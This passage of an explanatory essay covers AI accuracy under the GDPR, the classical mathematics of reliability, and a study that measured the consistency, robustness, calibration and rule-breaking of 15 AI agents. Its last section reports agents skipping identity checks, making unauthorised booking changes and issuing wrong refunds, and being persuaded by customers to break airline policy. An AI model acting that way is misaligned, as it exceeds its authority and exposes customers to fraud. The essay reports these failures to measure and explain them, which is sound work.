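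The most drastic remedy is to remove false material from the training data and retrain the model. This is slow and very expensive for the sake of one person, and it helps only if false material caused the error. noyb argues that the Norwegian man cannot be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. But noyb also says that ChatGPT made the story up. If so, there may be nothing to remove, and a retrained model could invent another false story. Kalai and colleagues have proved that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text. In *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the ICO likewise accepts that accurate training data will not stop hallucinations, although it can "constrain the margin of error". A large AI developer told the ICO that it would be impossible even to verify the personal data in training sets, because there is no reliable source to check it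 against.

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for personal information. OpenAI told the Garante that it had done this for private or sensitive information about people other than public figures. This should prevent many false statements, but the Norwegian man still received a false biography of himself.

For a simple fact such as a birthday, retrieving the answer from a corrected source is the closest equivalent to a clerk correcting a database record, though no method makes it as certain that the error is gone as correcting the record does.

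### Whether a false output breaks the law

noyb argues that OpenAI breaches Article 5(1)(d) by knowingly letting ChatGPT produce false and defamatory statements about people. On its view a disclaimer cannot cure the breach. Nor can a filter, because the GDPR covers data that a company keeps to itself as well as data that it shows to others.

However, Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, not perfection. If every false statement about a person were a breach, nobody could lawfully offer a chatbot that discusses people, because every chatbot is sometimes wrong. A better question is what OpenAI could reasonably have done. Here noyb's case looks fairly strong, because web search did stop the murder story. That suggests a practical step existed, although it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have taken it sooner.

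OpenAI's defence to the Garante was that it had warned users since ChatGPT's launch that replies could be wrong, that no language model can be 100% accurate, and that a November 2023 study had found its models to have the lowest hallucination rate among the main services. The study is a weak answer to this charge because it is evidence about output accuracy. A low average error rate does not help the man in the murder story, just as 9,999 correct records do not help the patient whose year of birth is wrong.

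In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, considered the warnings. According to the Garante Privacy's summary of its report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But users are likely to take the replies as accurate anyway, so the company must explain how the system generates them and how limited their reliability is. The taskforce held that these explanations serve the separate duty of transparency and do not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy. It did not decide how much more the company must do. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the report contained only "preliminary views".

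The taskforce seems right about disclaimers. The ICO's label applies to a particular entry, so readers can use it to judge how far to trust that entry. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes applies equally to the man's real home town and to his invented crimes, so readers cannot use it to tell which detail is true.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, people cannot demand that a company correct the model itself, but they keep their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out.

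Researchers have got language models to reproduce training text word for word, including people's contact details, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models never contain personal data. That view fits cases where a model invents a murder story better than cases where it repeats a memorised telephone number. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It told national authorities to judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract such data from the model.

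Hamburg and noyb both accept that the law applies to a chatbot's replies, but they differ on what the company must still do once the false replies have stopped. By Hamburg's reasoning, OpenAI had nothing left to correct in the model once ChatGPT no longer called the man a murderer. noyb thinks the duty continues for as long as the false information may remain in the model.

Another position is that the accuracy required depends on the system's purpose, and the wording of Article 5(1)(d) gives this some support. The ICO says that a model people use for inspiration can be less accurate than one they rely on for facts. Respondents to its consultation generally agreed, but disagreed about who is responsible for accuracy. AI developers said that the businesses and consumers who use a model define its purpose and so bear the main responsibility. A financial services respondent said that developers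 remain primarily accountable for the quality of the output, even if they cannot foresee every use. Creative industry respondents questioned whether creative uses need less accuracy, because an invented output can still misrepresent a real person. One law firm worried that developers would put less effort into accuracy if disclaimers were enough to comply.

Judging accuracy by purpose works for the hospital alarm because the alarm has only one purpose. ChatGPT has no single purpose, but a person asking it a question often has a specific one. Someone who asks who a named person is presumably wants facts. A provider that has added web search to answer such questions will also find it hard to argue that factual answers are not part of the purpose.

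### The Italian fine and the pending cases

The best-known European case against ChatGPT did not resolve these issues. In March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about people. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI let people have inaccurate data about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

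The fine was not for inaccuracy. The Garante Privacy imposed it for five other things:

- OpenAI had not notified the Italian authority of a data breach in March 2023.
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began.
- It had given people inadequate information about how it used their data.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not properly carried out an information campaign that the authority had ordered in 2023.

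The Garante sent the charge of inaccuracy to the Irish Data Protection Commission instead. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its EU base. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognized as its EU base on February 15, 2024. The Garante considered that the other violations had ended before then, so it could still punish them. It classed the inaccurate outputs as a continuing violation because OpenAI was still developing its accuracy measures.

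On March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision. It held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have transferred all of it to Ireland once the Irish subsidiary gained recognition, because the Garante had not yet issued a final decision. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion and rejected the distinction between finished and continuing violations, because an authority's power to act should not depend on first examining the nature of each violation. Since the court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, it did not consider the other nine, so it did not rule on whether the company had broken the law.

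Lawyers disagree about what happens to the five charges. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, and they fear that no authority can now punish it (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). Their objection matters less for the charge of inaccuracy, because the Garante thought that conduct was still going on when Ireland took over.

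The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court in June 2026, when PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* covered the judgment. No appeal appears to have been reported since. The Garante says its decision is "temporarily removed" from its website.

noyb's complaints have not produced a ruling either. Of the nine developments in older cases that noyb lists for 2025, none concerns the birthday. Datatilsynet passed the murder story to the Irish authority, and noyb still listed that case as pending 20 months after filing it. The last entry in the case log is an update from the Irish authority, dated June 30, 2025.

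## Reliability: performing as required, over time and under stated conditions

An accuracy figure describes how a system performed on one set of cases. The hospital also needs to know whether its alarm will keep working through the winter, which is a question of reliability. NIST takes its definition from the ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness, in which a reliable item is one that can perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A reliability claim that leaves out any of these four parts is hard to test.

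"As required" means someone must state what the system has to do. If the hospital's contract requires Alarm A to catch at least three-quarters of infections each month, the alarm has met the requirement. If the contract requires it to sound for every infected patient, its 40 misses are failures, which occur about once every 18 hours.

Reliability is defined as performing "without failure", so measuring it means counting failures, and people can only count the ones they notice. If the alarm and the laboratory both miss an infection, the hospital never logs the failure.

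The time need not be measured in hours. An ISO (2024) amendment to its quality standard for railways allows engineers to count cycles, running hours or kilometres. For the alarm, the natural unit may be one check on one patient. The length of the interval matters a great deal, because 99% reliability is poor over an hour but very good over ten years.

According to the same standard, the conditions may include maintenance and modes of operation. The maker of Alarm A might therefore add a yearly service to the alarm's operational design domain. Failures outside the stated conditions do not count against the reliability claim, so buyers have reason to check whether the supplier has defined those conditions too narrowly.

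ISO also distinguishes observed reliability, which is based on past failures, from forecast reliability, which expresses how confident people are in an item given the record of comparable items and what they know of its present state. The hospital wants a forecast but can only collect observations. Most difficulties with reliability figures arise in inferring the forecast from the observations.

### Two other meanings of the word

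ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI, uses the cybersecurity definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results". Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, uses the same definition in its entry for internet-connected devices, *reliability* (2020). The definition mentions neither a time nor conditions, so nobody can calculate a reliability figure from it.

A committee ran into this problem when it tried to plan a standard for measuring AI reliability. Its outline, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), repeats the AI vocabulary's definition and adds a second term, "reliability level", for failure-free operation over a specified period under stated conditions. The outline also says that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair or safe.

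Statisticians and examiners use "reliability" in another way. IADC Lexicon's *Reliability*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, lists the engineering definition next to one for examinations, in which reliability is the extent to which scores stay the same across times, places, versions of the exam and examiners. This definition doesn't require the scores to be correct, so an oral thermometer that always reads half a degree too low is highly reliable in this sense. Similarly, a researcher who calls an AI benchmark reliable may mean only that a second run would produce nearly the same score, even if the answer key is wrong.

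### Consistency, reproducibility, robustness, validity and availability

Consistency is one of several properties that are easy to confuse with reliability in the engineering sense. A system is consistent if it gives the same result each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. Alarm B is perfectly consistent because it is always silent, but it is unreliable because it fails every infected patient. A program that summarises patients' notes can be reliable without being consistent, if it words its summary of the same notes differently each time but still includes everything the doctors require.

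Reproducibility concerns test results. If another hospital repeats the maker's test of Alarm A with its own staff and computers and also finds that the alarm catches 80% of infections, the result is reproducible. But a test that takes an afternoon could miss a fault that crashes the alarm every Sunday night, when the records system makes its backup.

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances change. An alarm that works for years with Celsius thermometers and goes wrong when the ward switches to Fahrenheit may be reliable under its stated conditions, but it isn't robust.

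Validity depends on whether the requirement was the right one. An alarm required only to sound above 38.8°C may do so without failure for ten years and still detect infection poorly.

Availability is the degree to which a system is operational and accessible when people need it. *ISO 25010*, a web page on the software quality standard, lists it as one part of reliability, along with freedom from faults, the ability to keep working despite faults, and the ability to recover afterwards. A system with higher availability can still fail more often. If the alarm's server crashes once an hour and restarts within a second, it is available 99.97% of the time but will almost never get through a 12-hour shift without a failure. A server that runs perfectly for six months and then spends a week under repair is available only 96% of the time, but nearly every shift passes without a failure.

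Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their measures of agent reliability because it depends on the servers, not the agent's behavior. That makes sense for comparing models, but a hospital buys the whole system, so it also needs to know the system's availability.

### The mathematics of failure rates

The simplest model of reliability assumes a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda). If λ is small, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about λ, however long the system has already been running. To survive *t* hours, the system has to survive every short slice of time in turn. Multiplying the chances for ever shorter slices gives

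R(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

where R(*t*) is the probability of running for *t* hours without a failure. With one failure per 1,000 hours on average, λ is 0.001, and the chance of getting through 100 hours is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. The chance of getting through 1,000 hours is only 36.8%. A "mean time to failure of 1,000 hours" is therefore not a promise that the system will last that long, and nearly two-thirds of such systems fail sooner.

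This also applies to software, although software does not break like a light bulb. According to the software site arc42, software does not wear out, and its failures come from faults in requirements, design and code, or from changes in its surroundings. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), explains where the randomness comes from. The faults are in the program from the start, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and only some of them set off a fault. If each input has a probability *p* of setting off a fault and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the chance of running for *t* hours without failure is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *Kt*. For small *p*, this is very close to exp(−*Kpt*), the same curve as before.

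The same multiplication applies to a task with many steps, all of which must succeed:

| Number of steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will finish about one in three 100-step tasks. To finish nine out of ten, it can make only one mistake in about 950 steps on average.

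Each of these formulas relies on assumptions that are often false. A machine's failure rate is rarely constant over its life, since new parts may have manufacturing defects and old ones wear out. A program's failure rate changes with its inputs, and may rise on a busy night. Failures are also not always independent. When a ward installs the wrong thermometers, the alarm fails for every patient there at once, so the hospital has more trouble-free days than the formula predicts and some much worse ones. The step-by-step calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent may repair a mistake if it checks its work. Without that check, it may build twenty further steps on the mistake.

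Ord tested the simple model on AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Kwa and colleagues had measured the length of tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the length at which each of several agents succeeds half the time. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, this length is the agent's half-life, and the agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long. Ord found that the model explained the data well.

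The hypothesis of a constant failure rate has since lost support, and Ord has withdrawn it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. A κ (kappa) of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The fits put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for humans. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 6% of four-hour tasks at a constant failure rate, but about 20% if κ is 0.6.

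*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can produce the same curve even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks and has a 2% chance of failing at each step of the others. Its average success rate on the first step is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 36.6% expected if every step of every task had a 99% chance of success. The risk within each task stays constant, but the average risk falls because the agent fails at more of the hard tasks with each step, leaving a greater share of easy ones. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will finish a particular job should therefore test it repeatedly on jobs of that kind, because a curve fitted to a mixture of tasks does not show the risk for any one kind.

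### What a reliability claim costs to prove

Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes a very long test. If the probability of failure on each use is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once in *n* uses, so if there were no failures, the tester can reject higher rates with 95% confidence.

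This "rule of three" means that a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 trials without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures in a table, along with those for 99% confidence, where the bound is 4.6/*n* and 460,000 trials are needed. At 10,000 checks a month, the hospital would need 30 months without a failure to establish the bound at 95% confidence. One failure would raise the number of checks needed to about 474,000.

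The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If a perfect alarm and one that fails once in a million checks both passed 300,000 checks without a failure, they would have the same bound.

The arithmetic is easy, but it holds only under strict conditions. The probability of failure must stay constant, each trial must be independent of the ones before, the log must contain every failure, and future inputs must come from exactly the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "exactly" because software may have a hidden maintenance mode, which technicians enter through a special combination of inputs that does not appear in the normal operating records. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will stop doing its job each time, even after years of records without a failure.

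They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours would have revealed this dependence, because the signal had always been available.

Some systems come close to meeting the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood cite protection systems in nuclear power plants, some of which start from the same state each time, respond to a short series of readings and then reset. The hospital alarm is fairly similar, since it checks each patient afresh. But infections spread within a ward, so patients' results are not fully independent, and the laboratory does not detect every miss.

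#### When the required failure rate is extremely low

Reliability requirements for aircraft software can be too strict to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli considered software that must have a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

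They then examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions as bugs were removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and just finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

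The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Rabanser and colleagues raise the same concern about having several AI agents vote, because language models often share training data and make related mistakes.

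Despite these results, software reliability can still be measured in some cases. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure even very low failure rates in a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time. If the software receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The infeasibility result applies to extreme requirements, whereas a hospital that would accept one failure in 1,000 checks needs only 3,000 checks without a failure.

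### The test mileage of self-driving cars

The same problem is acute for self-driving cars because road deaths are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles when the paper was published. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million.

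The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to test a claim about them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

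Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers on the same sorts of streets:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

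The evidence on injuries is strong. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. One adjustment favours the company, because the human figure for crashes causing any injury includes an estimated 32% that people did not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, and it implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

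Waymo's record does not show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The second row of the table includes fatal crashes, but Waymo does not report them separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Their total mileage happens to be close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that threshold is the wrong one for Waymo because it uses the death rate on all US roads. As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it covers only crashes that human drivers had, not any new kind that the software might cause.

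The stated conditions matter here too, because the comparison leaves out freeways and the cities have no appreciable snowfall. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). On the streets compared, human drivers' injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a benchmark from the wrong streets could easily create or hide a difference of this size.

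A crash is also only one way for a taxi to fail. A car that stops in the road and blocks traffic has not performed as required, but these figures include it only if there is a collision. An earlier statistical study, cited in the ISO/IEC outline, instead counted "disengagements", occasions when a test driver had to take over. The same fleet can have very different reliability figures under these two definitions of failure.

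### Whether the definition fits AI agents

A self-driving taxi has a fixed kind of job and a natural unit of use, the mile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to AI agents, because it presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of use and a bounded set of operating conditions, all of which they consider ill-defined for agents at present. I think they are right about general-purpose agents, but less so about agents with a narrow job.

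Failure can be hard to define for an agent, which may reach the correct result by an unsafe route or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. An airline's agent might rebook the right flight after skipping the check on the caller's identity. The airline can write the identity check into the requirement, so that skipping it counts as a failure. But it cannot list every unwritten rule in advance, and its log will not record failures that break the rules it overlooks, so the rule of three will give a bound on the failure rate that is too low.

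The pattern of use, which engineers call the operational profile, is a harder problem. It is the mix of demands that a system meets in service. A general-purpose agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so testers have no fixed mix to sample from. This difficulty predates AI agents. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to use an operating system in critical equipment and has records of about 100 million failure-free hours. They doubt that the customer could ever show that the new use will involve the same inputs, because the sequence of inputs an operating system receives between being switched on and switched off hardly ever repeats exactly.

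The third part of the argument, about operating conditions, has two points. Rabanser and colleagues first note that agents are stochastic, meaning that the same input can lead to different behaviour. The mathematics can handle randomness, as it does for coin tosses, but it requires a constant probability of failure and independence between trials. An agent that starts each task afresh may come close to meeting these requirements, but one that carries notes and files from one task to the next does not, because an early mistake can affect many later tasks. Their second, much more serious objection is that software, data and users' behaviour keep changing around the agent, so the conditions of last month's test may no longer hold.

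An example in the ISO/IEC committee outline tests the argument well. An agent reads its users' emails and calendars and proposes times and places for client meetings. It fails if it proposes overlapping meetings or invites the wrong people. The developers can collect these failures, fit a statistical model to them, correct the causes and check the model's forecast against later use. All three notions are reasonably clear here because the job is narrow and the pattern of use comes from a single office. The resulting figure would apply to that office and might be quite wrong for another.

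The classical definition therefore seems usable for an agent with a specific job, a written requirement and a fixed version. An agent that people can ask to do anything currently has no single failure rate to measure. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of harm as a first step towards the classical approach, but these measure something different from classical reliability. For example, an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the highest possible score for consistency of outcomes.

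### Drift and silent updates

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time. It can occur even if the software stays the same. Suppose the hospital tested Alarm A in the summer, and in December influenza causes fever in many patients who don't have the dangerous infection. The alarm might then wrongly sound for 10% of uninfected patients instead of 5%. False alarms would rise from 490 to 980 a month, and the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 24.6% to 14%.

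Changes in people's behaviour can have a similar effect. If doctors begin to order blood tests earlier in an illness, the alarm will receive results from a stage of infection that was rare in its training data. A test before purchase cannot reveal such later changes. NIST treats reliability as a goal for a system's entire lifetime and says that organisations often assess it through continued testing or monitoring.

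Developers update models partly to correct for drift, but an update can also change a system's output for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley describe what happens when users cannot tell why the output has changed. A nurse who has worked with Alarm A for a year knows roughly when to trust it. After an update, that experience may no longer apply, and she may see no warning on the screen. Two hospitals with nominally the same product can also have different alarms if they install updates at different times. Ferrario and Hatherley make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often this misleads people.

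Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing a change to a system only when it is large enough to affect how much someone should rely on the system. Users who were told about every change would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject a ban on updates, since a system that is never updated gradually becomes less suited to the world as the world changes.

A system can change without its developer knowing. In another example from ISO/IEC, a company builds a product on a language model that it uses over the internet, through a connection that always leads to the latest version. Newer versions are generally better at the product's task, but occasionally one stops producing output in the format the rest of the product expects, and the product fails until somebody rewrites the instructions to the model. A change that improves the model can therefore make the product less reliable.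 The outline suggests that developers count these breaking changes and estimate their frequency, as they would for other failures in a complex system.

Any such change weakens the earlier test evidence, because the rule of three assumes that all the trials test the same unchanged system. Suppose Alarm A has passed 300,000 checks without a failure and the supplier then installs an update. If there is a 1% chance that the update contains a fault that makes the alarm fail once in 1,000 checks, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, which is as large as the upper bound the hospital took 30 months to establish.

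The hospital can test for a fault of that size in about nine days of normal use, because 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of revealing it. Restoring the original bound by testing alone would take another 30 months, and the supplier will probably have sent several more updates by then.

Test results from before an update may still be useful if engineers can show that the update did not change the tested behaviour. In an ordinary program, they can sometimes prove that a changed line has no effect on a particular function. This is much harder for a retrained model, because its weights are not divided by function. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, and recommend that organisations repeat their reliability tests automatically with every update.

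The driverless taxis' record has the same limitation. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison, and it uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new release is ready. The combined 271.3 million miles are therefore good evidence about the past releases as a group. Their value as evidence about the next release depends on how closely it resembles the earlier ones and how well the approval process works.

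## How accuracy and reliability come apart in measured systems

Two versions of Alarm A could be equally accurate but fail in different ways. Suppose each sounds for 160 of the 200 infected patients in a typical month, a sensitivity of 80%. The steady version misses the same 40 patients however often it checks them, while the erratic version has a one-in-five chance of missing an infected patient on each check.

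One way to tell them apart is a score called outcome consistency, which measures how far a system gets the same result when it repeats a task. If a system succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

This value is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average over all tasks. For the steady alarm, *p* is 1 for 160 of the infected patients and 0 for the other 40, so its score is 1. For the erratic alarm, *p* is 0.8 for every infected patient, so its score is 0.6², or 0.36.

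The difference matters when the hospital runs an alarm more than once on each patient. The table is based on the assumption that the erratic version's false alarms are also random and the steady version's are not.

| How the hospital uses the alarm | Steady: missed infections | Steady: false alarms | Erratic: missed infections | Erratic: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40 | 490 | 40 | 490 |
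| Two runs, either can sound the alarm | 40 | 490 | 8 | 956 |
| Three runs, majority decides | 40 | 490 | 21 | 71 |

With two runs, the erratic alarm misses an infected patient only if both runs fail, which happens for 4% of infected patients (0.2 × 0.2). But each uninfected patient has two chances to set off a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. A majority vote of three runs reduces both kinds of error for the erratic alarm, but repetition doesn't improve the steady alarm's accuracy.

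The steady alarm has a different advantage because its 40 missed patients probably have something in common. If laboratory results show that most of them had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, nurses can examine every patient who has taken it. No such rule would help with the erratic alarm, because it is equally likely to miss any infected patient. The hospital can therefore guard against predictable errors once it knows the pattern, and it can average out random errors over repeated runs if they are independent. A second run would probably not help, for example, if a spoiled blood sample caused the first error.

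### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents often behave erratically, so testers run them several times on each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all *k* runs succeed. If an agent has a probability *p* of success on a task and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*.

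Three agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ widely on these figures:

| Agent's chance of success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | Almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | Almost 100% | 58% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The figure a buyer needs depends mainly on whether anyone can easily tell a success from a failure. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let an agent try eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@8 is the relevant figure. An airline whose agent handles refunds has no such check, so it needs pass^8. If eight customers ask for the same refund and the agent handles each request once, pass^8 is the probability that it handles all eight correctly.

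### An experiment with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. People typically score above 90% on them. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors in the answer key.

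Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o rephrase the instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. They made the agents' tools fail at random, for example by timing out. They also changed the format of the data, so that a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had GPT-4o check the record of the run for broken rules.

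They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from the overall scores of the 15 agents on the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | Meaning of a score of 1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | All runs of a task succeed, or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Runs use the same actions equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
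| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take the same steps in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs use the same amount of time, money and computing | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Tool failures do not lower accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | New data formats do not lower accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Rephrased instructions do not lower accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
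| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for every success than for any failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is 100% for every success and 0% for every failure | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | No task involves a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Broken rules do no harm | 0.39–0.88 |

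The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

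#### Consistency and robustness

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more.

The least accurate agent succeeded 17% of the time but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten other agents, because repeated failure also counts as consistent.

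Most agents coped well with tool failures and new data formats, but rephrased instructions caused more trouble. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems more serious than a typing mistake. Tool failures may have caused less trouble partly because the fault test was mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail, but the published code then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls would therefore have left the agent with a fault to handle.

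#### Confidence

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, has improved much less. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help a supervisor with time to check a third of its work choose which third to check.

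On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, equals 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that reported 50% confidence on every task would score 0.75 regardless of how it performed, and nine of the 15 agents scored lower than that.

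#### Broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean how often agents break rules and how much harm results. On τ-bench, the judge model checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where customers persuaded the agent to break the airline's policy. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model, and the newest models broke the fewest rules.

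Accuracy did not predict compliance well among the better agents. On the dashboard, an agent with 47% accuracy and another with 79% both avoided violations in 97% of tasks. An agent that completes its task may still have skipped the identity check, which a fraudster could exploit.

The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the harm scores on the dashboard are less reassuring. The metric gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and subtracts the average from 1. Ten of the 15 agents scored 0.50 or less, so their violations were of at least medium severity on average. The metric's labels are also more lenient than the judge's instructions, which class the exposure of personal data as "high", with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10. The metric counts scores in that range as medium.

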